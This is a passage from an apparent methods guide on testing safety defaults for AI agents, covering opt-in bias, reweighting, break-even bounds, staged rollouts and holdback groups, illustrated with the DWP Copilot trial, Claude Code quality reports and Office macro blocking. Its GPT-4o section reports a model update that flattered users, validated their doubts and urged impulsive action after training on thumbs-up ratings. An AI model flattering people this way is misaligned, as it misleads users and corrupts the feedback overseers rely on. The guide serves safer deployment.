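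Consent procedures can also leave out the people who most need protection. *Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research Inclusion?* lists low income, limited literacy, inflexible jobs and caring responsibilities among the barriers to inclusion. Several people interviewed for *Stakeholders' views on the ethical challenges of pragmatic trials investigating pharmaceutical drugs* pointed out that people who know they are in a trial may behave differently. A user who has just agreed to a study of dangerous agent actions will probably watch the agent more closely for a while.

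The obvious objection is that people have a right to decide whether to be experimented on, even if a company is free to change its product. A developer could reply that everyone can still change the setting and is told in a general notice that defaults may vary. This reply is weaker for passive users, who are passive largely because they don't read notices or change settings. It is weakest for people who don't use the product, such as a colleague whose files the agent deletes. They can't opt out, though they would face the same risk if the developer released the default to everyone.

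The need for consent also depends on risk. One bioethicist interviewed for *Stakeholders' views* thought that an unapproved product always requires consent, but was open to discussing exceptions for approved ones. An added filter that has been available as an option for a year resembles an approved product. A new system that replaces the user's own approval of an agent's actions is closer to an unapproved one, because it could leave careful users less safe than before. A developer has good reason to test such a system first on planted cases and informed volunteers, even though the results can't settle whether it should be the default.

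A developer could adopt the conditions that health research uses for waiving consent. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* discusses three: the study must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver. *Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* adds that wanting to study real-world practice is not enough by itself to justify a waiver. These conditions make it much easier to justify comparing the optional and default versions of an added protection than including a no-access arm that withholds it. If the expected harm is serious or irreversible, the study probably fails the minimal-risk condition, and the developer should ask for consent and accept a less representative sample.

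A company has an interest in the outcome of its own trial, so people outside the product team should review the plan and be able to stop the trial. Everyone involved should agree on a limit on harm before it starts. In the comparison of optional and default, for example, the reviewers might first check the results after 20,000 sessions in each arm, when they would expect 92 harmful sessions in the optional arm. They could stop the trial if the default arm had at least 35 more harmful sessions than the optional arm. The trial would stop at this check about once in 200 times if the default made no difference to harm, and about three times in four if it raised harm by half. Both figures assume independent sessions, so a real rule would have to allow for users with many sessions. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the plan should also fix the number of checks. A single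 severe incident, such as the loss of a customer's whole database, should pause the trial regardless of the counts.

If everyone can already switch the setting on, there is less urgency to stop a trial early because the default is working well. Early results that look good enough to stop a trial also tend to exaggerate the benefit, and passive users' behaviour may still be changing, as it was in Sacramento's first summer.

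## Estimating a default's effect when only opt-in data exist

Developers often have to choose a default without having randomised it. They may have only results from volunteers, records of how everyone used the assistant and responses to a few invitations. Estimating the default's effect from these data requires assumptions about passive users. Reweighting the volunteers' results requires the strongest assumption, that the recorded traits account for every relevant difference between volunteers and other users. A method from economics instead requires an assumption about how the effect changes as more reluctant people join. Calculating bounds requires the weakest assumptions, but usually gives a range instead of a single figure.

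### Reweighting volunteers to resemble other users

Suppose a developer randomly assigns some volunteers to see a new warning before the assistant sends a file to someone outside their company. Suppose also that the warning prevents 12 harmful sessions per 10,000 among beginners and 4 per 10,000 among experienced users. Only 20% of the volunteers are beginners, so the trial's average effect is 5.6 per 10,000. Among users who haven't joined the trial, 70% are beginners.

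Reweighting keeps the effect measured in each group and changes how much each group counts:

estimated effect = sum over groups of (s_g × t_g)

Here s_g is group g's share of the target population, and t_g is the effect among volunteers in that group. The target population is the users who haven't joined, a mixture of passive users and active leavers. The estimate is 0.70 × 12 + 0.30 × 4 = 9.6.

Weighting each volunteer by s_g / v_g, where v_g is the group's share of the volunteers, produces the same result. Each beginner then counts 3.5 times and each experienced user 0.375 times. Relying heavily on a few beginners makes the estimate less precise, so a trial with 10,000 volunteers provides about as much information as one with 3,900 equally weighted people.

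With many traits, most groups would be too small for this, so analysts estimate a propensity score, which here is the probability that a person with given traits volunteers. A volunteer with score e receives a weight of (1 − e) / e. If one person in ten in a group volunteers, each volunteer therefore represents the nine who did not. Matching instead pairs each non-joiner with the most similar volunteers in each arm of the trial and averages the differences between the arms.

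A developer can also model how the effect varies with people's traits and use the model to predict the effect for everyone else, or combine such a model with weights. The combined ("doubly robust") estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are right, but the developer must still have recorded the traits that matter.

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, applied these methods to an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people. The participants were voters in Miami-Dade County who had answered a survey. Egami and Hartman adjusted for age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party to estimate the effect on all adults in Florida. The new estimates were close to the originals but less precise. They would be wrong if something unrecorded, such as interest in politics,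 influenced both who took part and how much the conversation changed their views.

### When the missing trait matters

Suppose the warning's effect also depends on how carefully people review the assistant's planned actions, and the developer doesn't record how careful they are. Careful users read the warning, while careless users usually click through it. Three quarters of the volunteers are careful, but only a quarter of the other users are. The table shows how many harmful sessions the warning prevents per 10,000.

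| | Careful users | Careless users | Average among volunteers | Average among users who haven't joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 15 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Experienced users | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The true effect on users who haven't joined is 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 2 = 4.8, half the reweighted estimate. After weighting, the volunteers match the other users exactly on experience, and the developer can't detect the error from its own data.

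The unadjusted figure of 5.6 was closer to the truth because two errors partly cancelled out. The volunteers included too few beginners, which lowered the estimate, and too many careful people, which raised it. Reweighting corrected only for the shortage of beginners. Similarly, in the Sacramento electricity experiment, adjusting for income would have moved the forecast further from the true result.

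The developer can still calculate how few careful users there would have to be to change its decision. If a share c of the users who haven't joined are careful, the default prevents 2.4 + 9.6c harmful sessions per 10,000 among them. Suppose the warning is worth its inconvenience if it prevents at least 3 per 10,000. The default is then justified if at least about 6% of these users are careful. This calculation requires an estimate of how much the warning's effect depends on users' care, which the developer could get by recording how long a sample of volunteers take to approve actions.

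### Two uses of adjustment

Analysts use weights and matching for two purposes. The first is to make people who have a setting comparable with people who don't, so that a difference in harm reflects the setting. The second is to make volunteers resemble the people whom the default would affect. Analysts need both adjustments when they use records of people who chose the setting for themselves, but only the second for a randomised trial among volunteers, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable.

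Matching each person who switched a setting on with a similar person who didn't can at best estimate the setting's effect on people who opt in. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) warns that even a careful causal study often provides little guarantee that the effect holds in other populations.

The two jobs can also require data on different traits. If executives whom attackers target opt in more often than others, they can make a setting look worse than it is. But their higher risk doesn't affect the second job if the setting prevents the same amount of harm for them as for everyone else. Care in the earlier example, by contrast, changes how much people benefit from the warning, so it matters for the second job even when randomisation has handled the first.

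### The Department for Work and Pensions' Copilot trial

Between October 2024 and March 2025, the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 3,549 staff, all in central offices. Frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, received none. The department's evaluation (DWP, 2026) reports that licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served, and often at a manager's discretion.

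Unlike the Department for Business and Trade, DWP also surveyed staff without licences. It selected them at random within business areas and grades to match the licence holders on both. In total, 1,716 licence holders (48% of those invited) and 2,535 staff without licences (27%) responded.

DWP then estimated the difference between the groups nine times for each outcome, adding controls step by step. The table shows four of the nine versions. Job satisfaction and satisfaction with the quality of one's own work are in points on a seven-point scale.

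| Adjusted for | Time saved (minutes) | Job satisfaction | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Directorate, grade, gender, age, job category and health condition | 11 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus interest in and experience with AI | 19 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The six demographic and job traits made little difference, partly because the groups were similar in them. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, none of the six had an association above 0.16 with holding a licence, compared with 0.34 for experience with AI and 0.48 for initial interest in Copilot. A personnel database would have contained most of the six traits but probably neither of the other two.

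Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimated time saving from 11 to 19 minutes. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so comparing them with less keen colleagues hides part of the saving. The 95% confidence interval before the adjustment, 9 to 14 minutes, did not include the later estimate, because such intervals account for chance but not for a trait left out of the analysis. The same adjustment lowered the estimate for job satisfaction and barely changed the one for quality, so enthusiasm among volunteers doesn't always make a product look better.

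The 19-minute figure is also open to doubt. DWP describes it as a daily saving across eight routine tasks, but its estimates for the individual tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average 19, so the figure appears to be an average per task. The eight estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of licence holders said Copilot saved them more than an hour. Either the two kinds of question measured different things or the groups still differed after adjustment.

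DWP acknowledges that it could not control for workplace culture or individual motivation, and that licence holders may have been more engaged or had more complex work. People with good experiences may also have been more likely to answer the survey. DWP collected no data before the trial, so it asked licence holders about their initial interest after they had used Copilot for months. If using Copilot changed how they remembered that interest, adjusting for their answers could introduce a new error. DWP thinks selection may have led it to overestimate the benefits, although its main adjustment for selection raised the estimated time saving.

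The evaluation did not forecast the effect of licences across the whole department. DWP made the people without licences resemble the licence holders, whereas a forecast would have to make the licence holders resemble everyone else. It would also need separate estimates for staff with high and low interest in AI, because nobody can reweight a single average. No weighting could cover frontline staff, since none of them had a licence.

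### Extending the effect to more reluctant users

How reluctant people are to join can sometimes stand in for traits that nobody recorded. The economists Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, build on this idea with the marginal treatment effect, which is the average effect on people at a given level of reluctance. Rank all users from the most to the least willing to join, and let u be a user's position on a scale from 0 to 1. For a safety setting, the marginal treatment effect is

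MTE(u) = average of (Y0 − Y1) among users at position u

where Y0 and Y1 are a user's rates of harm without and with the setting. (Heckman and Vytlacil define it within groups that share the same recorded traits, and subtract in the other order.) If an invitation raises take-up from a to b, the reduction in harm across all users is the area under the curve between a and b:

∫ MTE(u) du, from u = a to u = b

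An opt-in trial covers only the left end of this curve, while a default covers nearly all of it. To learn how the curve slopes, the developer needs to vary the strength of the invitation. Product teams often show different invitations to random groups of users to see which attracts the most clicks. If the developer can link those groups to data on later harm, it can use the same test to estimate part of the curve. The numbers in the following example are again invented.

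| Invitation | Users who switch the setting on | Harmful sessions per 10,000 among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the settings page | 10% | 47.6 |
| Email | 20% | 45.6 |
| Pop-up window | 30% | 44.0 |

The email brings in another 10% of users and prevents 2.0 more harmful sessions per 10,000, so the effect on those users is 2.0 / 0.10 = 20 fewer per 10,000. The effect on the next 10%, who respond only to the pop-up, is 16 fewer, so the effect shrinks as users who are more reluctant join.

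Estimating the effect of a default that 95% of users keep requires extending the curve far beyond the pop-up's 30% uptake. A straight line through the two estimates is 26 − 40u. It reaches zero at u = 0.65, so the setting would increase harm among the most reluctant users. Compared with the notice, the default would then prevent 4.25 harmful sessions per 10,000. A curve that stays at 16 for everyone whom the email doesn't persuade fits the data equally well, and under that curve the default would prevent 14 per 10,000.

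Real estimates are also imprecise. *Endogenous Selection and Spillovers* (2026) reports an effect curve that falls from 0.031 at a resistance of 0.1 to −0.022 at 0.4, for people with average exposure to treated neighbours. The 90% intervals run from about 0 to 0.064 and from −0.065 to 0.018, so the data don't establish that the effect changes sign. A developer with estimates this imprecise would know little about the effect even on the 40% of users most willing to join.

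Still, the effect could change sign. In Oregon, health insurance increased emergency room visits among people who took it up because of an experiment, whereas visits fell after Massachusetts expanded coverage. Kowalski extrapolated the Oregon results to people who had remained uninsured and estimated that insurance would have reduced their visits. Massachusetts already had higher coverage, so its reform reached healthier people who resembled some of this group. This could explain why the states' results differed, but the explanation depends on the extrapolation.

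To extend the curve, a developer has to assume its shape, that the invitation affects harm only by persuading people to join, and that the effect at each level of reluctance stays the same when the policy changes. Heckman and Vytlacil call this last assumption policy invariance. They set aside effects that arise from the scale of a policy, which here would include attackers adapting to a safeguard that everyone has.

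*Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment* (2020) adds that people must keep the same place in the ranking of reluctance under both policies. A default can violate this condition. Someone who closes every pop-up unread looks extremely reluctant when the setting is optional, but will keep it if it is the default. Someone who reads the pop-up and dislikes the setting will switch it off. The ranking matters little if 95% of users keep the default, because the forecast then averages over nearly everyone. If a third of users would switch the setting off, the developer also needs to know which users they are.

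With only two strengths of invitation, the developer has a single estimate and no slope. *Sharp Bounds on Treatment Effects for Policy Evaluation* (Han and Yang, 2020) shows how to calculate the range of policy effects that remains possible in this case, and applies the method to medical insurance. The range narrows as the analyst adds assumptions, for example about the shape of the curve.

### Bounds and the break-even rate

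Some decisions don't require a precise forecast. Suppose 20% of users opted in to a setting and harm occurred in 0.2% of their sessions. The developer expects 95% of users to keep the setting if it becomes the default, and will accept harm in at most 0.5% of sessions with the setting on. The 95% consists of 20% joiners and 75% passive users. Let h be the rate of harm in passive users' sessions with the setting on, and assume everyone uses the assistant equally often.

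If the developer assumes nothing about h, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the overall rate under the default could be anywhere from 0.04% to 79%. Kowalski places such bounds, which use only the range of possible outcomes, in the tradition of the economist Charles Manski. They are rarely narrow enough to settle a decision, but they show how much any more precise estimate depends on assumptions.

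Break-even analysis asks how high h could be before the default becomes unacceptable:

(0.20 × 0.2% + 0.75 × h) / 0.95 = 0.5%

h = (0.475% − 0.04%) / 0.75 = 0.58%

The default fails only if passive users' rate of harm exceeds about 0.58%, nearly three times the volunteers' rate. If passive users were harmed at twice the volunteers' rate, the overall rate would be 0.36%, well within the limit. At five times the volunteers' rate, it would be 0.83%, which exceeds the limit.

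The ratio of the break-even rate to the volunteers' rate is less certain than it looks. If the volunteers' 0.2% comes from 20 harmful sessions out of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%, assuming independent sessions. From the bottom of that interval to the top, the break-even rate only falls from 0.60% to 0.55%, but the ratio falls from 4.9 to 1.8. The ratio is also lower if reviewers miss incidents. If they find only half of the harm, the volunteers' true rate is 0.4%, and the default fails once the passive users' rate is about a third higher than that.

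For an added protection, such as a filter, the best check is often how much harm non-joiners experience without it. Suppose harm occurs in 0.4% of their sessions, and that non-joiners are the 75% of users who are passive and the 5% who are leavers. The passive users' rate is highest if leavers experience no harm, and is then 0.4% × 80 / 75, or about 0.43%. As long as the filter doesn't make passive users less safe on average, their rate under the default will also be at most 0.43%, which is below the break-even rate. This argument doesn't work for automatic review that replaces the user's own approval, because some careful users could become less safe.

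Without data on passive users, the developer can look at differences among the volunteers. If even the least careful tenth have harm in only 0.3% of their sessions, the default would fail only if the average passive user's risk were nearly twice theirs. If the least careful tenth have a rate of 0.9%, failure is much more plausible. The developer can also compare people who joined immediately with people who needed three reminders. If the rate doubles from the first group to the second, people who never joined may be at even higher risk. Results from a similar setting that is already a default may also help.

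People who behaved similarly before a change may still respond to it differently, as the Sacramento households did. If the developer can't rule out a rate above 0.58% for passive users, it needs data from people who received the setting by default.

A default can stay below the limit and still make passive users less safe, as it would if their rate were 0.3% without the setting and 0.4% with it. The developer should therefore calculate a second break-even point, at which passive users are as safe with the setting as without it.

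### People, treatment, outcome and context

A developer also needs to be clear about what it is generalising. Egami and Hartman distinguish four dimensions: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context, such as the time and place. Studies rarely analyse any of these. In the *American Political Science Review*, only 11% of experimental studies from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed whether their results would generalise.

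DWP's next step shows why all four matter. In April 2025 it gave all staff a free version of Copilot. DWP limits its conclusions to the licensed version. Anyone who used the trial to forecast the effect of the free one would have to extend the results in several ways:

| Dimension | In the trial | In the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly volunteers and nominees in central offices | All staff |
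| Treatment | Copilot with access to the department's data | A free version without that access |
| Outcome | Time that staff reported | Work that the department completed |
| Context | A six-month trial in central offices | Everyday use, including in Jobcentres |

Reweighting can help with the first row, but only for traits that vary among the people studied. Egami and Hartman treat a trait that doesn't vary in the study as a matter of context. For example, nobody in the Copilot trial did frontline work, so reweighting can't be used to estimate Copilot's effect on it. They recommend designing the study so that its treatment and outcome are as close as possible to the real ones, because correcting for differences afterwards requires assumptions that are hard to defend.

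For a safety default, the treatment differs from the trial's if volunteers read an explanation of the setting before switching it on, while other users find it already on. The outcome differs if the trial counted flagged sessions but the decision depends on lost data. Time is also part of the context, and Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings lose validity faster when the thing under study changes quickly.

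Egami and Hartman also separate claims about the size of an effect from claims about its direction. A break-even calculation requires an estimate of size, but direction may be enough to decide whether a protection that imposes little burden deserves further testing. To test whether the direction generalises, they recommend deliberately including varied people, treatments, outcomes or contexts and counting how often the effect has the same sign. When they applied this to survey experiments on political bias in the United States and Denmark, 11 of 12 estimates supported the prediction for opposition supporters and 8 of 12 supported the one for government supporters.

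The method assumes that the effect of interest lies within the range of effects in the study. A developer can make this more plausible by recruiting people it expects to benefit least, such as those who dismiss most warnings. But if every volunteer pays more attention than the typical passive user, the effect on passive users could fall outside the range, and even its direction would be uncertain.

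## Staged release and monitoring after the switch

Developers can use the release to collect any data they need from people who received a setting by default. They often start with a few per cent of users and expand over days or weeks, so that a fault reaches fewer people. If they choose at random who gets the new default early, each stage is also a randomised comparison, much like the trials described earlier.

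### Releasing in random order

Before the release, the developer randomly assigns users to numbered waves, keeping colleagues on the same company plan together. It then switches one wave at a time to the new default. Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial, in which groups such as hospital wards start a treatment at different times until all of them have it.

Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) explain in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that comparing each group before and after its start date is unbiased only if nothing else is changing the outcome. Comparing groups that have started with groups that are still waiting, both measured on the same date, is unbiased if the start dates are random.

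In the earlier three-arm example, 46 of every 10,000 sessions were harmful when the setting was optional and 37 when it was on by default. Suppose the developer phases in the default over four weeks and, in the third week, replaces the model with one that attempts riskier tasks.

| Week | Users on the new default | Harmful sessions per 10,000, old default | Harmful sessions per 10,000, new default |
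|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 46 | 37 |
| 2 | 25% | 46 | 37 |
| 3 | 50% | 60 | 48 |
| 4 | 95% | 60 | 48 |

Within each week, the new default cuts harm by about a fifth. But the overall rate rises from 46 before the release to about 49 in week 4, so a before-and-after comparison would make the default look slightly harmful. Pooling the four weeks also understates the benefit, because most sessions under the new default come from the weeks with the riskier model. With equal traffic each week, the pooled rates are 49 under the old default and 46 under the new one, a reduction of only 7%. The developer should compare the groups within each week and then average the differences.

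Comparing switched and unswitched accounts on the same date can mislead if the release order depends on users' plans. Suppose free accounts have 30 harmful sessions per 10,000 under the old default, company accounts have 70, and the new default cuts both by a fifth. If free accounts switch first, their rate falls to 24, which looks like a two-thirds reduction when compared with the companies' 70. If companies switch first, their rate falls to 56, but the new default seems to nearly double the harm because free accounts are still at 30. Starting with the most willing users also brings back the selection bias of an opt-in trial.

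Randomising the order of release also requires enough groups. Hargreaves and colleagues criticise a plan to introduce a treatment in four hospital wards in order of their expected number of patients, and note that four wards are very few even for a randomised study. A developer that randomised the order of release across four countries would have the same problem.

In a staged release, some users wait longer for a protection that the developer believes in. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers can't justify such a delay if its main purpose is to measure an effect they don't doubt. If the main aim is to deliver the benefit and a phased introduction is unavoidable, randomising the order is valid and gives better evidence than most alternatives.

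### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, it told the agent to write less, which made the agent's code worse.

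The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Developers can measure overlapping changes separately if they keep a random group of users on the old version of each setting.

Anthropic's internal tests had found medium effort only slightly less capable and much faster. After complaints, Anthropic added notices and a more visible selector, but most users kept the medium setting. Neither the complaints nor the low rate of switching showed how medium effort affected them. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. It has since promised gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before being released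 more widely.

If a developer cuts its price in the same month it introduces a new default, the lower price could attract beginners, who may have more accidents. The developer can avoid attributing those extra accidents to the new default by comparing random groups with the old and new defaults within the same week, provided it also assigns new accounts at random when they sign up.

### Stages and the rollback rule

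*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn releases new features. LinkedIn can expand a release from 1% of users to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, skipping stages when the risk looks low, and it advises teams to stay at 50% for at least a week. An even split gives the most precise comparison. One day's results mostly reflect heavy users, while a full week also includes people who use the site less often.

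Before each expansion up to 50%, LinkedIn estimates a risk and compares it with a limit set in advance:

risk = size of the relative change × share of users affected × share who would have the feature

Suppose a new default raises the rate of failed tasks by 10% among the people it affects, who are half of all users. Expanding to 25% of users has a risk of 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 1.25%. If the limit is 1%, the developer can expand to 10% of users but not to 25%. LinkedIn sets minimum values for both the share of users affected and the share included in the expansion, so a very harmful change can't pass just because it reaches few people.

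Some of LinkedIn's choices are unsuitable for a safety default. It tolerates up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature whose risk exceeds the limit, but only a 1% chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable one. If the data are still inconclusive after a week, it expands the release. For a default that could let an agent destroy files, wrongly expanding is the worse error. Expansion should wait if the first week is inconclusive, because rare harm may not have appeared yet.

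A rollback rule states in advance what result would make the developer restore the old default. It should name the measure, the limit, the evidence required and the person who can act on it. Burns (2025) points out in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* that a new model or prompt usually makes some answers better and others worse. Developers therefore need to measure the effect across many uses.

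A developer who tests the accumulated results every day for a month at the usual 5% level has more than a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Netflix can stop faulty releases automatically because it uses a statistical method that allows continuous checking while keeping the overall false alarm rate fixed. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a method that chooses the size of the next stage using a preset probability of damage, and can return the release to zero users.

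A rollback can't recover deleted files. Users who stopped reading an agent's commands because a second model was checking them also may not start again when the approval prompts return.

### The holdback group

After the last wave, the developer can leave a random 5% of users on the old default as a holdback group. In the example, detecting the difference between 46 and 37 takes about 46,000 independent sessions in that group if everyone else has the new default. If each user contributes many similar sessions, it takes several times as many.

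The holdback group should receive every update except the one under study. In 2021, LinkedIn kept 2% of members out of more than 100 experiments at once to measure their combined effect. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) reports a significant effect on the representation of men and women, but the comparison alone can't show which of the changes caused it.

*SQR* recommends a long holdback only to answer a specific question, such as, for a safety default, whether people still read a warning after three months. The developer should set an end date, let members of the holdback group switch on the protection themselves, and keep assigning a share of new accounts to the group so that it doesn't consist only of long-standing customers.

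Product teams already use holdback groups to measure engagement. *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) proposes measuring a product's effects on health in the same groups, to keep the combined effect of many releases from becoming more harmful over time.

### What to track after the switch

Each of these measures should come from both the holdback group and users on the new default, in the same week.

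| Measure | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Opt-outs by user type | A low overall rate can hide a high one among people with dangerous tasks |
| Workarounds | People may leave the setting on and still avoid it |
| Harm per session | A fall may mean that the setting works, or that risky tasks have moved elsewhere |
| False blocks | A sudden rise may reflect a new model or new kinds of work, even if the safeguard is the same |
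| Results for new accounts | These users have no habits from the old default to unlearn |

Suppose 5% of users switch a safeguard off, but they account for 40% of the sessions in which the agent can delete files. The safeguard then covers 95% of users but only 60% of these sessions. The developer should check what those users were doing before they switched it off, and whether it had wrongly blocked their actions.

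Workarounds are hard to count because they can happen outside the developer's records. When the default stops an agent from running a command, the programmer may copy the command and run it by hand. If it then deletes the wrong folder, the developer has no record of the harm, and the default looks safer than it is. Users may be working around the default if they abandon a type of task right after several blocks. The developer can then use a short survey to ask them where they did the work instead.

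If 12% of existing users opt out but only 3% of new users do, some existing users may be opting out because the change disrupted their habits, and the overall rate could fall as new users arrive. New users are also less experienced, so to measure the effect on harm, the developer should compare them with new users in the holdback group rather than with existing users.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, warn that short tests include too many highly active users. These tests miss people who don't use the product during the test and those who join later.

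### Early and lasting effects

In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish novelty effects, which fade as people lose interest in a change, from primacy effects, which grow as people get used to it. The passive households in Sacramento fit the primacy pattern, since their response to critical-peak pricing increased in the second summer.

High early use of a new feature can also reflect confusion. On its msn.com home page, Microsoft replaced a button for its Outlook.com email site with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank quickly over the following days. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and Microsoft stopped the test early. If many users open a new safety menu in its first week, some may likewise be looking for a feature that has moved.

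Releasing a warning to randomly assigned groups in phases can show how its effect changes as users get used to it, separately from other changes over the same period. Suppose that in week 9 the holdback group has 46 harmful sessions per 10,000, users who first received the warning that week have 34, and users who have had it since week 1 have 40. The warning prevents 12 harmful sessions per 10,000 at first but only 6 after eight weeks, perhaps because people stop reading it. All three groups use the same model in the same week, so a model update can't explain the smaller effect. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each wave, even those who have stopped using the product.

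Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to discuss how well short tests predict long-term effects. Most thought effects often change in size but rarely reverse. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. A developer that judged a content filter by one month of activity could therefore reject a filter that people would come to value. These findings are about how much people use a product, and harm may develop differently.

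### When attackers respond to a default

Macros are small programs inside Office documents that automate repeated tasks. Criminals also used them to install malicious software through email attachments. Organisations could use an optional policy to block macros in files from the internet, and in 2022 Microsoft made blocking the default.

The security company Proofpoint tracked attackers' email campaigns before and during the change. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports that the attackers' use of macros fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using certain other file types rose by 175%. According to Computer Weekly, campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June.

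Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that macros had almost disappeared from the company's campaign data by early 2023, but that criminals continued to test new methods and copy one another. IBM found that attackers used some of the replacement file types much less in 2023, probably because email filters had become better at catching them.

The optional policy had left attackers with many unprotected targets and little reason to change methods. A default removed most of those targets. An invented example shows how this affects a trial. Suppose that, of every 100,000 users, 10 suffer an attack through macros and 2 through other files, and that a block stops all the macro attacks. Once the block becomes the default, attackers shift from macros to other files. Macro attacks fall to 3 per 100,000 among people without the block, while attacks through other files rise to 6 per 100,000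 for everyone.

| Stage | Attacks per 100,000 users without the block | Attacks per 100,000 users with the block |
|---|---|---|
| Small randomised opt-in trial | 12 | 2 |
| After the default changes | 9 | 6 |

In the trial, the block appears to prevent 10 attacks per 100,000 users. Once the block is the default, the rate for protected users is 6, down from 12 before the switch, so the real gain is 6. Comparing protected users with the holdback group shows a gain of only 3, because the holdback group also benefits when attackers give up on macros. Random assignment can't correct the trial estimate or the holdback estimate, since protecting one group changes the attacks on the other. The developer should therefore also track all harm over time, including kinds that the safeguard was never meant to stop.

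Proofpoint's figures are also limited because they count campaigns rather than victims and come from a before-and-after comparison. Microsoft announced the changes for the two kinds of macro in October 2021 and February 2022. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, some business versions received the default only in October 2022 or January 2023, so much of the shift came before many users had the protection. Microsoft also released the change by update channel (the schedule on which a customer receives new versions) rather than at random, and organisations on slower channels probably differ from others in ways that affect their risk.

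According to the security company Venafi, Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022, citing user feedback and the need to make it easier to use, and resumed it less than two weeks later. Rules for rolling back a protection should distinguish evidence of harm from complaints about inconvenience, because attackers benefit when a protection is withdrawn for being inconvenient.

Scale can cause problems even without attackers. If users can appeal to a human reviewer when a safeguard blocks them, the review team may keep up when 5% of users have the safeguard but fall weeks behind when everyone does.

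### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

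OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in comparison tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results and released the update.

The user tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People often enjoy flattery, so these measures could improve as the behaviour got worse. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and believes this helped to weaken the training signal that had limited flattery. It had no specific test for flattery before release, so its offline tests missed the problem, and the user tests couldn't measure it in enough detail.

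The update went to everyone and was never opt-in, so its failure is not evidence that volunteers differ from passive users. A larger random sample would probably have rated the update well too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A slower staged release would have exposed fewer people and left more time for complaints, but the test results would have revealed the problem only if the tests had measured flattery or its effects.

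In May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments don't show how OpenAI handled later releases.

OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before some releases. These volunteers may notice faults that the company's tests miss, but their feedback is a poor basis for estimating how often a model harms people who rely on it for emotional support. Those people may be less likely to volunteer or to see flattery as a fault.

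### A checklist for published claims

*Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* introduces a reporting standard for medical trials with random start dates. Researchers should report whether and how they adjusted for time, because more of the data under the new treatment come from later dates. A developer that claims a default is safe should report at least the following. The examples describe an imaginary release.

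| Item | Example of an adequate statement |
|---|---|
| Population | All personal accounts used in the past year, plus new accounts |
| How chosen | Random waves, assigned before any announcement |
| Comparison | A random 5% kept on the old default, measured in the same weeks |
| Denominator | Harmful sessions per 10,000 sessions of everyone assigned, and harmful sessions per user |
| Period | Twelve weeks, with a new model in week 3 and results compared within each week |
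| Exclusions | Company accounts, and the 8% of users who don't allow anyone to review their sessions |
| Opt-out rate | 5% of users, who account for 40% of sessions with permission to delete files |
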